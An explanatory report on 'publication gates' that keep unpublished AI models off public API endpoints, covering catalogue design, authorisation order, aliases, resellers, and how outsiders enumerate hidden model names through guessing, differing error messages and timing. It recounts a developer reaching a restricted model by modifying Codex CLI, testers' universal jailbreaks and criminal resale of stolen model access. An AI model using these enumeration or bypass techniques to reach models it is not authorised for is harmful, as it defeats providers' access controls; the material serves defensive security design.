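# Limiting public AI interfaces to published models: the exposure risks of model endpoints

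## Model endpoints and what it means to publish a model

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell most of them as a service over the internet. The model stays on the company's servers. A customer's software sends text to a network address, called a model endpoint, and gets an answer back. The same companies also run models they have not opened to the public, often on the same servers and behind the same programming interface as the models they sell.

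Outsiders sometimes find unpublished models, and sometimes manage to use them. One precaution is a publication gate, a check that lets public interfaces list and serve a model only after its developer has marked it as published. A model is published once its developer has announced it and opened it to a stated public, such as all paying customers. An unpublished model is running but closed to that public, because it is internal, experimental, built for one customer, or in limited preview with named partners or testers.

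How much an access control protects a model depends on what an outsider wants. It can keep strangers away from an unreleased model, but it does not stop a paying customer from copying a model that every paying customer may query.

### The path of a request

Suppose an insurance office wants software that summarises letters. Its programmer opens an account with a model provider and creates an API key, a long secret string that ties each request to the account. (API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that one program may send to another.) The software sends a message to the provider's endpoint. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the message carries the key, the interface version the software expects and, for some keys, the workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account) in which the request should run. The message also contains the letter and a model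 identifier, the name of the model that should answer. Anthropic's sample code uses "claude-opus-5-5".

Before any model runs, the server has to identify whose key this is and check whether the account has used up its allowance for the minute, which providers count in requests and in tokens (fragments of words). It should also check whether this caller may use this model. A publication gate depends on this authorisation check. If the request passes, the model produces its summary and the server returns it with a unique request number and the identifier of the customer's organisation. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the company's servers also report how many milliseconds the request took and how much of the allowance is left.

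The server identifies a caller only by an API key, so anyone who copies the key can make requests in the owner's name. This is why OpenAI tells customers to keep keys out of web pages, phone apps and code repositories. Cancelling a leaked key takes effect within seconds, but the customer may take much longer to learn of the leak.

One model can also have several endpoints. Anthropic's customers can reach its models through its own API or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on some of those platforms the cloud company runs the service itself. A rule about who may call a model therefore has to hold at every endpoint, including those that another company runs.

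Customers' software can use the listing call to get a catalogue of the model identifiers they can use. In OpenAI's *List models*, each entry has an identifier, a creation date, an owner and, where OpenAI has set one, a shutdown date. The sample reply lists one model owned by OpenAI and two owned by an organisation, so the catalogue can evidently include private models as well as public ones. Anthropic's *List Models* describes a fuller entry, which includes the model's abilities and its lifecycle stage. An "active" model is open to new customers. A "deprecated" model is available only to organisations that already had access, and requests to a "retired" model fail. None of these stages covers a model that has not been released.

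A server that leaves a model out of its catalogue may still respond to someone who enters the model's name, because listing models and requesting an answer are separate operations. Security researchers call the search that exploits this kind of gap enumeration. Model enumeration means finding out which models exist behind an interface by listing them, guessing their names or comparing the server's responses.

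### Why unpublished models run on live servers

An unreleased model would be safest on a machine with no connection to anything, but it would be of little use there, and developers want to work with their new models well before they sell them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the practice to grow, because a company whose models speed up its own research gains a lead that helps it pull further ahead.

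There are already signs of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statements that its staff used the model Mythos widely during the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the preview version. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers were asked what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small and these are only forecasts, but one participant said that a developer may hold back its largest model because customers could copy it through an endpoint, and sell cheaper models trained on its answers instead.

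Safety testing is another reason. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4. Outside testers also need access from their own offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The testers found several ways past the classifiers, including universal jailbreaks (wordings that defeat the safeguards on almost any topic), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

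Some models serve a single customer. A bank may pay for a version trained further on its own documents, which has to answer the bank's software as promptly as any public model while staying invisible to other customers. Partner previews similarly have to be available to a selected group and hidden from everyone else. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI opened GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a model for security specialists, to selected defenders of critical infrastructure (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026).

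Nobody outside the companies knows how many such models are running at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies internally deployed systems as a particular gap in what the public and policymakers know about AI development.

### Four things that can leak

The mildest exposure is revealing that a model exists. A journalist who sees an unfamiliar name in a catalogue may infer that a launch is near. A rival may learn more from it. Charnock and colleagues give early knowledge of a new training run as an example of sensitive business information. But knowing about a model does not let anyone use it. In 2025, the public knew that an experimental OpenAI model had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but had no way to query it.

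The ability to call a model is more serious. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *query access* in its glossary and defines it as the capability to send queries to a trained model and obtain its predictions or generations. Some of the people who want it are hobbyists with no bad intent. On 8 November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex-Mini, but only inside its programming tool Codex and an extension for a code editor; general access through the API was to come later. The next day Willison (2025) described in *Reverse engineering Codex CLI* how he had reached the model directly. Codex is open-source software, so he took a copy and had Codex itself add a command that would send any prompt he liked, using the tool's normal login. The server rejected one version with the error "Instructions are not valid", apparently because the tool's standard instructions were missing. After those were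 restored and his own message was added, the model responded with a poor drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

No harm came of this. OpenAI had announced the model, and Willison's account entitled him to use it in Codex. But OpenAI had meant to restrict how people used the model, and the restriction depended largely on the design of a program that runs on the customer's computer, where the customer can change it. Criminals would have stronger reasons to try something similar. A model that security professionals receive with weaker safeguards would also be useful to criminals who break into computer systems. A stolen key or a guessed address may be enough to reach such a model, as incidents at xAI and with Anthropic's Mythos have shown.

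A rival can use a model's answers to copy its behaviour. It might send the model a hundred thousand programming problems, keep the solutions and train its own model to produce similar ones. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and it is an ordinary way to improve a small model when the other model's owner permits it. Without permission, it is a form of model extraction, which means learning a model's parameters or reproducing its behaviour by querying it. Distillation does not always need much data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. Distillation is limited by the need for a stronger model to learn from, but it can spread advanced abilities quickly, even from models whose owners keep the inner workings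 secret.

Those inner workings are the parameters, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine every answer. A state that wanted a model for its own weapons laboratories would prefer the parameters to any number of answers, because it could then run the model on its own machines, where no provider could watch it or cut it off. Preventing a thief from taking the parameters as a file is a matter of ordinary computer security and has little to do with endpoints. An extractor instead tries to calculate them from the model's replies. NIST (2025) reports research showing that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Because NP-hardness describes the general case, some methods may still work on particular models or recover part of one, and NIST describes attacks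 that compute parameters algebraically. NIST adds that attackers often extract a model as a step towards another goal, since knowing the parameters lets them prepare much stronger attacks on the original.

A publication gate directly limits outsiders' ability to discover a model and call it, by removing its name from public catalogues and refusing requests that use the name. News of the model can still get out through staff, partners or a careless web page. The gate also protects the model's behaviour and parameters, but only indirectly and until publication, because outsiders cannot collect answers from a model they cannot call. After publication, the remaining protections are measures such as query limits and monitoring for suspicious queries, which NIST says "can be circumvented by motivated and well-resourced attackers".

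Limiting public interfaces to published models may not fully protect a secret model, even before it is published. If a developer distils its secret model into a cheaper one and sells that, a rival who copies the cheaper model probably obtains some of the secret model's abilities, even though the secret model itself was never exposed.

### Degrees of publication

A gate needs a definition of "published", which is harder to settle than it looks. LMSYS, a research group that lets the public compare AI models, defined a model as unreleased if its weights (parameters) are not open and no public API or service offers it (quoted in Willison, 2024). By that test, GPT-5-Codex-Mini was released in November 2025, because anyone with the right subscription could use it in Codex, even though OpenAI had not yet opened it to API customers.

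Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, proposed replacing a yes-or-no test of release with a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. These levels mainly describe the form in which people receive a model. For a gate, it is more useful to rank models by who may call them, which gives a slightly different scale.

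| Degree | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer's own staff | Mythos, late in its development |
| Named partners | Organisations that the developer has chosen | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Verified customers | Customers who pass an identity or purpose check | GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber |
| All customers | Anyone with an account in good standing | Claude Fable 5.2 |
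| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware | DeepSeek-R1 |

A model can be publicly announced but available to only a few users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* presents two models with the same capabilities, of which Fable 5 was released widely and Mythos 5 is offered only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme. Very few people may use its successor, Mythos 5.1, either, but Anthropic's public page *Claude Mythos 5.1* lists its price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same as for Fable 5.1. A gate with a single "published" setting would either hide a model that is publicly known or let everyone call a model that is restricted. The gate has to record to whom a model is published, and treat permission to see it listed separately from permission to call it.

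For cybersecurity, OpenAI offers the same model at two levels of access. By default, GPT‑5.5 refuses to write a working attack for a publicly known software flaw, but it complies for verified defenders. If they ask it to try the attack on a live target, it offers only defensive checks. A preview version, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, writes a program for attacking live targets and, in OpenAI's example, tests it by breaking into a local test service. OpenAI does not expect the preview version to be much more capable than GPT‑5.5 and trained it mainly to refuse less. Restricted access is therefore valuable here more for what the model is permitted to do than for greater capability, and the developer has to decide on access to each combination of model and safeguards.

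A developer can also restrict access to a model after releasing it. Anthropic had to interrupt access to Mythos 5 in 2026, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page links to a later notice that a set of American organisations had regained access after the US government approved. A developer can withdraw access only while it runs the servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this arrangement, in which a developer offers a model through an interface it controls and can enforce its rules, monitor use and withdraw permission. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw access, and a publication gate has no further role.

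### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Much of the evidence about gates comes from the companies that operate them. Interface documentation shows what a provider promises, and security standards show what engineers consider good practice, but a server can behave differently from its documentation. Researchers can calculate how long it would take to guess an identifier and test how reliably a model can be identified from its answers. Internet scans count the servers that respond to strangers, but they mostly find servers that people have set up for themselves and reveal little about the interfaces of large developers.

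Incident reports prove that a particular failure can happen, but they cannot give its rate, since nobody counts the leaks that went unnoticed. On copying, mathematics can show what a set of answers must reveal about a model's parameters. Controlled experiments can show how good a copy an extractor gets for a given number of queries, though usually with smaller models and tidier conditions than those of a commercial service. Company and government records describe actual copying campaigns, of a size no laboratory would attempt, but these companies and governments often have a commercial or political interest, and outsiders can seldom inspect the logs. Previews and outside reviews show what developers and the public gain when someone opens an unpublished model on purpose, and therefore what may be lost by limiting public interfaces to published models.

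## How a publication gate works, from interface documentation and security standards

A publication gate starts with a catalogue of every model the developer runs, including those it wants to hide. Each entry records the model's status, who may see the model listed, and who may use it. The server checks the catalogue when a caller requests the list of models, and again when a caller sends a request to a particular model. Developers can easily forget the second check.

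Take an invented developer with five models. Alder-2 and Alder-2-mini are on sale. Alder-3 is in limited preview with one partner, a software company. Alder-2-Bank is a version of Alder-2 that the developer trained further on a bank's documents, and Alder-4 is internal. The catalogue might look like this:

| Model | Status | Who may list it | Who may call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-2 | Published | Anyone | Anyone with an account |
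| Alder-2-mini | Published | Anyone | Anyone with an account |
| Alder-3 | Limited preview | The partner and staff | The partner and staff |
| Alder-2-Bank | Customer-specific | The bank and the staff who maintain it | The bank and the staff who maintain it |
| Alder-4 | Internal | Staff | Staff |

When the bank's software requests the list of models, the server identifies the caller from the API key and returns only the models whose status allows outside callers and whose entry gives the bank access. The bank gets Alder-2, Alder-2-mini and its own model, while the partner gets Alder-2, Alder-2-mini and Alder-3. A visitor without a key sees only the published models.

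The separate columns for listing and calling allow for models, such as Mythos 5, that many people are allowed to know about but few are allowed to use. In 2025, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service models* publicly described computer-use-preview, an experimental model that operates a mouse and keyboard, but customers had to register and get Microsoft's approval before using it.

### What happens when someone calls a model

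Suppose the bank has heard of Alder-3 and sends it a request. A full gate handles the request in this order:

1. The server reads the API key and finds that it belongs to the bank.
2. It works out exactly which model the request means, since some names are aliases that point to another model.
3. It looks for that model in the catalogue. If the model has no entry, or the entry has no status, the server refuses.
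4. It checks whether the bank is among Alder-3's permitted callers. The bank is not, so the server refuses and logs the attempt.
5. Had the bank passed, the server would now have checked the rest of the request, such as the length of the text, and run the model.

The length check comes last because messages about mistakes in a request are especially likely to leak information. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025; updated by NIST in March 2026) advises servers to identify the caller first, then check permission, and only then look for mistakes. If the server told the bank that its letter was too long for Alder-3, the bank would learn that Alder-3 exists. A carelessly worded refusal can reveal just as much.

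Chandramouli and Butcher describe three ways a permission check can fail. The check may be missing, so that any valid key opens any model. It may test the wrong permission, such as whether the bank may use the text service rather than whether it may use Alder-3. Or the check may work, but the reply may contain more than the caller should see. For example, if the developer's planners added a field to each catalogue entry naming the model's intended successor, a customer entitled to read the entry for Alder-2 would learn about Alder-3. The server has to remove such fields before it replies to outsiders.

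### Why hiding the name is not enough

The next table compares three arrangements. With no gate, the server shows its whole catalogue to anyone and runs any model for anyone with a valid key. A list-only gate filters the catalogue but still checks only the key when a request arrives.

| Caller and action | No gate | List-only gate | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous visitor lists | All five | Alder-2, Alder-2-mini | Alder-2, Alder-2-mini |
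| Anonymous visitor calls | None | None | None |
| Bank lists | All five | Alder-2, Alder-2-mini, Alder-2-Bank | Alder-2, Alder-2-mini, Alder-2-Bank |
| Bank calls | All five | All five | Alder-2, Alder-2-mini, Alder-2-Bank |
| Partner lists | All five | Alder-2, Alder-2-mini, Alder-3 | Alder-2, Alder-2-mini, Alder-3 |
| Partner calls | All five | All five | Alder-2, Alder-2-mini, Alder-3 |

Without a gate, there are seven cases where an outsider can see a model the developer meant to hide from them, and four where an outsider can use such a model. The list-only gate prevents all seven sightings but none of the four uses. The bank can still use Alder-3 and Alder-4. The partner can still use Alder-4 and, worse, Alder-2-Bank, which may reproduce information from the bank documents it was trained on. They need only the right identifier, which they might find in sample code or a forwarded email,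 or guess.

Security engineers have known about this fault in other kinds of software for years. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes rankings of software weaknesses, calls it broken object-level authorisation. An object is anything a request can name, such as an invoice, a customer record or a model. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the example of an address ending in "shop1/financial_info". An attacker changes "shop1" to "shop2", and the server returns the other shop's financial information because it never checks whether the attacker is allowed to see it. An attacker can change a model identifier in the same way.

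According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, the fault arises because servers often keep poor track of their clients and rely on the identifiers that clients send. Auth0, a company that sells login software, notes that OWASP ranked it first in both the 2019 and 2023 editions of its list for APIs. The wider category of broken access control also came first in OWASP's 2021 and 2025 lists for web software in general. These rankings are good evidence that engineers often forget this check, but they cover all kinds of online services and don't give a rate for AI companies.

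Some of the usual remedies don't suit models. *API 01:2023* advises servers to take identifiers from their own record of the session and not from the client. A model provider can't do this fully because customers must be able to choose a model. The page also recommends random, unguessable identifiers. That would be easy for an internal model like Alder-4, but the identifier would then work as a password that every engineer on the project shares and copies into code. Chandramouli and Butcher think it prudent to hide internal details from attackers but do not count obscurity as security. The page's other main recommendation, a permission check on every request, protects Alder-4.

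### Publishing and withdrawing a model

Suppose an engineer starts a test model on a Friday evening and forgets to fill in its status. If the server treats a missing status as "no restrictions", every customer can use the model all weekend. If it refuses access instead, the engineer's colleagues get an error message and complain. Refusing by default is safer partly because people quickly report being wrongly denied access, while a customer who wrongly gets access to a better model has little reason to mention it.

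Chandramouli and Butcher describe a similar rule for software in general and call it a "ticket to the platform". An organisation can require each team to submit a specification of its API, including the permissions callers need, before the team runs anything on the organisation's servers. A model developer could likewise refuse to start any model that lacks a status, an owner or a list of permitted callers.

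A single edit to a model's status can open it to millions of people, so the gate should require approval from someone other than the person who requests the change. It should also record who approved the change, when, and for which callers. If a model turns out to be open by mistake, the record shows whether somebody decided to open it or the gate failed. The owner's name is also useful here. Chandramouli and Butcher want it in every API inventory so that whoever spots a problem knows whom to call.

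Published models must also be retired eventually, and providers document this stage in more detail than any other. When a model becomes generally available on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, Microsoft sets its retirement date 18 months ahead. After 12 months new customers can no longer use the model, and after 18 months every request gets the error "410 Gone". Microsoft defines an "existing customer" as an Azure subscription that has at some time deployed that version of the model, and a new subscription in the same organisation does not inherit the right to use it. A gate needs such precise definitions because a server can't apply a rule that leaves "current customers" undefined.

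Models made from another model can stay in service after the original is retired. Microsoft ended standard service for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, but customers' own fine-tuned versions of it may run until 1 October 2027. In the invented catalogue, Alder-2-Bank might likewise stay in service a year and a half longer than Alder-2, so it needs its own entry and end date.

Providers also differ in how they handle a model's catalogue entry after retiring it. Anthropic keeps retired models in its catalogue as a historical record. It lists them only for callers who ask to see them, and requests to use them fail.

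Sometimes a developer needs to reverse a decision to publish. In Azure OpenAI, a model's status can change from "preview" to "generally available" but never back, according to *Models*, Microsoft's reference page for the listing call. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early over security or compliance problems. Early retirement may be enough for a cloud company, but a developer in Anthropic's position with Mythos 5 has to cut off some callers while keeping others. It can only do so if the catalogue records permitted callers separately from status.

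### Ways round the gate

Aliases are probably the easiest way to get past a gate by accident. An alias is a second name that a developer can point at different models over time. Anthropic, for example, lets customers look up a model by its exact identifier or by an alias. Suppose the invented developer's alias "alder-latest" points to Alder-2, and an engineer switches it to Alder-3 for the partner's convenience. If the gate checks permission for the alias but not for the model behind it, every customer who uses the alias will get answers from the preview model.

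When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it automatically moved standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1, which had not been available for standard deployments until the upgrade added it in eight regions. GPT-5.1 was already published, so this exposed nothing, but the same mechanism would move customers to an unpublished model if somebody chose the wrong target. The gate therefore has to check the model that will actually run, every time it runs.

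Caches, which are stored copies that save a program from requesting the same data again, are a smaller problem if the developer stores the right things. *List available models*, from Poe, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, advises customers to keep a copy of the list for between one and 24 hours. A customer could therefore see a withdrawn model's name for up to a day, but this does no harm if the server refuses requests for the model. Stored permissions are more dangerous. If the developer ends the partner's access to Alder-3 at noon, but its servers store each permission for an hour, the partner can keep using the model until one o'clock. Storing permissions spares requests from waiting for a new check each time, but engineers should at least clear the stored copies when they withdraw access.

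Other companies' catalogues are harder to control, because cloud platforms and aggregators such as Poe keep their own lists. Google alone has one list for its Gemini API and another, described in Google Cloud's *Method: models.list*, for Model Garden, where customers look up models by publisher. Resellers can also misread the information they copy, because companies' rules differ. Anthropic warns that if a model's retirement date has passed but its status is still "deprecated", the retirement is late and customers should go by the status. Microsoft tells customers to treat a model as retired once the date has passed, even if the status has not been updated. A reseller that applied Microsoft's rule to Anthropic's models would hide some that still work, while one that applied Anthropic's rule to Microsoft's would offer some that no longer do.

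Resellers create a further difficulty because the developer's server usually receives only the reseller's key. If the partner in the example runs an aggregator, the developer's gate will accept any request for Alder-3 that carries the partner's key, so the partner's own gate determines whether its customers can reach the model. If outsiders trick the partner's program into using its authority for them, security engineers call that program a confused deputy. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that servers identify both the software that sends a request and the user it acts for. For a preview, the developer could require the partner to pass on a verified user identity with each request, or issue a key that works only from the partner's test systems.

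OWASP puts old interfaces and test systems in another category, improper inventory management. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, explains in *What Is Improper Inventory Management?* that unknown APIs commonly bypass security controls, and that most organisations can't answer basic questions about what they are running and where. Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023) describes how attackers get in through older versions that nobody has updated. OWASP's own entry gives the example of a beta server that lacked the main server's limit on request rate.

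This could happen in many places at a model provider. Each request to Anthropic or Microsoft specifies an interface version, which the customer chooses. If a developer added its gate only to the newest version, a customer could avoid the gate by requesting an older one. Nothing suggests that either company has made this mistake, and one gate behind all versions would prevent it. Test servers are riskier because unpublished models are most likely to be running there. Chandramouli and Butcher use the term "shadow APIs" for interfaces that staff build for debugging or testing, often without the standard security review.

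If the gate is only at the public interface, an intruder already inside the developer's network can bypass it and send requests straight to the machines that run the models. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest that services behind the gate should refuse all traffic that does not come through it. They would prefer a check at every service, because under the zero trust principle a request gets no privileges for coming from inside the network.

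A gate also can't help when the caller's permission is genuine but too broad. A staff key that opens all five Alder models is convenient for the engineer who holds it, but anyone who steals it can use all five too. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It includes a case in which criminals used stolen cloud credentials to find out quietly which models the accounts could use, then passed the access on to other criminals. Keys that open one model each and expire soon would reduce the damage. The July 2026 edition of *ATLAS* recommends identity checks for users of production models, monitoring of their queries and limits on staff access.

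The gate also does not stop paying customers from misusing Alder-2, since it is designed to let them in. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* covers attackers who use legitimate access to look for a model's weaknesses, and its *Extract AI Model* covers those who copy the model.

### What providers document

The listing calls of large providers follow the design above only in part, and they differ first in who can use them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, expect a key with the request. *ListFoundationModels*, the listing call for AWS's AI platform Bedrock, also specifies a "403" error for callers who lack permission. Poe answers anyone, which is reasonable for a list of models that are public anyway. *List Seer AI Models*, from the error-tracking company Sentry, covers the models that Sentry's AI tool Seer uses in production and describes the list as open to anyone.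 For a company that uses only published models, such a list reveals little more than its choice of suppliers. But if the company were trying out a developer's preview model in production, an open list would reveal that model.

Respan's *List models* comes closest to the listing half of a gate. Respan forwards its customers' requests to many providers' models, and its list shows every public model to callers without a key and the models their project can use to callers with one. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI call also depends on the caller, returning the models open to the customer's resource (the customer's instance of the service), including models the customer has fine-tuned. The sample reply contains a base model named "curie" and a fine-tuned version of it, much as the bank's list contains Alder-2 and Alder-2-Bank.

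AWS describes its model-listing call in two ways. The API reference says it returns the models "that you can use". AWS's *Get information about foundation models* (2026), a draft guide for its European cloud, says it returns all the foundation models that Bedrock provides. These can both be right only if every customer may use every model. OpenAI and Google's *Models* describe the listed models as "available" without specifying to whom. Anthropic's standard list includes deprecated models, which only organisations with existing access may call, so a new customer may well see names that it can't use. That is harmless, since those names are already public. The danger is that a customer could use a model that is not on the list, and documentation of a listing call doesn't show whether that can happen.

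Model statuses also vary by provider. AWS's *FoundationModelLifecycle* has only "active" and "legacy", with dates for the start and end of a model's life. Google's entries have no status field, so a program has to infer from the name or description whether a model is experimental. No provider documents a status for internal models. That makes sense for a public list, but a developer's internal catalogue needs more statuses.

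| Provider | Key needed to see the list | What the list contains, as documented | Status shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | "Currently available" models | Shutdown date only |
| Anthropic | Yes | Active and deprecated models; retired ones on request | Active, deprecated or retired |
| Google | Yes | Models available through the Gemini API | None |
| AWS | Yes | Models "that you can use" | Active or legacy |
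| Microsoft | Yes | Models open to the customer's resource, including its own | Preview or generally available |
| Poe | No | All publicly available models | None |
| Respan | Optional | All public models without a key; the project's models with one | None |
| Sentry | Unclear | Models that Seer uses in production | None |

The documentation can also reveal unannounced models. On its reference page, Anthropic lists the permitted values for a model's product line (haiku, sonnet, opus, fable and mythos) and says more may follow. Those names are already public, but if an engineer added a sixth before the company had announced the new line, and the website published it automatically, the gate on the models would not prevent the leak. Reference pages and code libraries therefore need the same approval as the catalogue.

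### Checking that the gate works

Documentation can't show that a provider's checks work, and sometimes it doesn't even make clear what the provider intends. On its page, Sentry says its list needs no authentication, then a few lines later tells callers to authenticate with a token. One of these instructions is probably left over from an earlier version. Wallarm, which sells API security software, treats improper inventory management as a process failure that leads to technical failures. Documentation gradually stops matching the real system when nobody audits it.

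Chandramouli and Butcher recommend tools that compare an organisation's written specifications with its live network traffic, which would reveal a forgotten server or an undocumented endpoint. They also recommend regular automated searches for missing permission checks, and tests that staff run whenever they change the software.

Such a test is simple to write for the invented developer. Five models and three outside callers make 15 combinations, and each needs two checks, one that tries to list the model and one that tries to call it by its exact name. Each of these 30 checks has a known correct result. With three endpoints and two supported versions of the interface, there are 180 checks, which a program can run after every change. The list-only gate would pass every listing check and fail four of the calling checks for each combination of endpoint and version. An outsider can't run the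 same test on a real provider because it requires the names of hidden models and other customers' keys.

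## How unlisted models are found: calculation and identification tests

An outsider who doesn't know the names of a provider's hidden models can try to guess them. Suppose a developer builds every model identifier from a tier, a version number and a date, with 3 tiers, 10 possible versions and 365 possible dates. That makes

3 × 10 × 365 = 10,950

candidates. If one of them belongs to a hidden model and all are equally likely, the guesser will find it after about 5,475 attempts on average. At one request a second this takes roughly an hour and a half, and trying the whole list takes three hours. Without the date there are only 30 candidates, which a program can try in half a minute.

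Most real searches would be shorter. If *k* hidden models share a list of *N* candidates, a guesser needs (*N* + 1) / (*k* + 1) attempts on average to find one of them. With five hidden models, that is about 1,825 attempts, or half an hour. A sensible guesser would also start with the most likely names. Combining three tiers, the next version number and the past 30 days gives only 90 candidates.

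Real identifiers follow such patterns. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot InvokeModel API errors in Amazon Bedrock?* includes the identifier "anthropic.claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022-v2:0", which consists of a company, a product, a version, a tier, a date and a revision. A model can appear in the catalogue before the date in its name. In *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a thread that priyata.kaneria started on OpenAI's developer forum, another user listed the creation times of OpenAI's audio models. The entry for "gpt-audio-mini-2025-10-06" dated from 3 October, three days before the date in its name. Someone guessing identifiers could therefore find more models by trying dates in the coming week as well as the past month.

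Finding a random 128-bit identifier by guessing would take an average of 5 × 10²¹ years at a billion guesses a second, because there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Some identifiers that look random contain a timestamp, and *The Oracle Problem HTTP Compliance* warns that a guesser who knows the approximate creation time can rule out most possibilities. Even so, UUID version 7, a common format, can leave 74 random bits for a guesser who knows the exact millisecond, and searching those would take about 300,000 years on average at the same speed.

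Even an unguessable name only delays discovery, because staff share names and copy them into code. An authorisation check stops outsiders from using a model even if they guess its name correctly. Outsiders have already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, partly through a guessed address.

### Replies that confirm a guess

These calculations assume that the guesser can tell a right guess from a wrong one. If the server has no authorisation check, the model answers. If the server refuses, the refusal may still confirm that the model exists.

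Login pages have long had this problem of revealing what exists through different error messages. MITRE's *CWE-204*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a page that displays "unknown username" when the name is wrong and "incorrect password" when only the password is wrong. An attacker can try names until the second message appears, and then needs only the password.

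Web servers can make the same mistake with status codes, the three-digit numbers in their replies. Code 404 means that the server found nothing, and 403 means that it refuses access. According to MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, a server's owner may send 404 in both cases to avoid acknowledging that something exists. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* says the company does this for private repositories, which are code collections that its customers keep hidden.

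OpenAI also returns the same 404 error for missing and forbidden models, stating that the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it". Amazon's Bedrock distinguishes the two cases. According to AWS, a wrong identifier, or a model missing from the chosen region, produces the error "The provided model identifier is invalid", while the error for a model closed to the caller's account says it "is not available for this account".

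An engineer at the Japanese IT company Classmethod received this second message in August 2026 when trying to call GPT-5.6 Luna on Bedrock. Each refusal repeated the model's full identifier, according to Classmethod's *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). This revealed nothing secret, because the model was publicly on sale. Neither AWS nor Classmethod describes what Bedrock returns for an unannounced model. If it returned the same message, people guessing identifiers could confirm the model's name without being able to use it.

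Refusals can also differ in speed. MITRE's *Observable Timing Discrepancy* covers operations whose different durations reveal something about a system. The gate described earlier for the invented Alder models has this weakness. The server refuses a made-up name as soon as it finds no catalogue entry, but it refuses Alder-3 only after also looking up the permitted callers.

Suppose that lookup takes 2 milliseconds and network delays have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The guesser first measures how long the server takes to refuse nonsense names, then needs (3 × 20 / 2)² = 900 requests per candidate name for a 2-millisecond gap to stand out by three standard errors. At one request a second, testing all 10,950 candidates takes 114 days, but testing 30 takes seven and a half hours.

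Sometimes the server includes the information in public data, so nobody needs to guess. On Google's developer forum, progmars asked in *What is the correct way to list the available models* why four entries in the list had the display name "Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview 04-17". One entry was that preview, while the other three had the old identifiers of experimental 2.0 models, such as "gemini-2.0-flash-thinking-exp-1219", but their version field contained "2.5-preview-04-17". Another user explained that the old names now led to the new model and that Google had kept them so customers' programs would not break.

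That was a user's interpretation, though it fits the data. The list didn't expose a secret, since it also contained the preview under its own name. But if Google had pointed the old names at an unannounced model, the version field could have revealed that model to anyone who made a listing call.

Other parts of an interface can also leak model names. AWS has a separate command that returns four availability statuses for a model, and its usage quota console can show a quota of zero for a model the account isn't allowed to use. The publication gate has to cover both.

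### Refusals that reveal nothing

The usual remedy is to return the same refusal for every model the caller may neither see nor use, whether or not it exists. The wording, status code and response time should all match. To equalise the times, the server can look up permissions even for made-up names, or hold each refusal until a fixed interval has passed. The refusals also have to match across endpoints. On Bedrock, Classmethod got a 401 from one route and a 403 from others for the same closed model.

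Rate limits slow guessing less than one might expect. If an account can try 10 unknown names an hour, finding the right one among 10,950 candidates takes 23 days on average. With 100 accounts, it takes five and a half hours. If there are only 30 candidates, one account needs three hours at most. GitHub warns that it may ban software that keeps sending requests after reaching a limit.

Alerts work better if they count different names instead of failed requests, because a customer's faulty program may send one mistyped name a thousand times overnight, whereas a guesser keeps trying new names. But an alert set at 20 different names would often miss someone with a list of 30, who needs about 15 attempts on average to find a match.

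Identical refusals make failed requests harder for honest developers to diagnose. OpenAI had emailed the forum user priyata.kaneria that "gpt-4o-audio" would remain available until January 2027, but requests for it failed. The error did not show whether the key, the account or the name was at fault. Another user eventually found that no model had exactly that name and that the real ones all had "preview" in theirs. Bedrock's error message revealed more, so Classmethod's engineer knew to open a support case, and AWS gave the account access to the model the next day.

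MITRE recommends error messages that are neither too cryptic for users nor too revealing. A provider can give detailed messages about published models and uninformative ones about everything else. If a customer types "alder-2-mni", the server can suggest "alder-2-mini", as long as it suggests only models that this customer may see. The server can also log the true reason for a refusal under the request number so that support staff can find it.

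### Identifying a model from its answers

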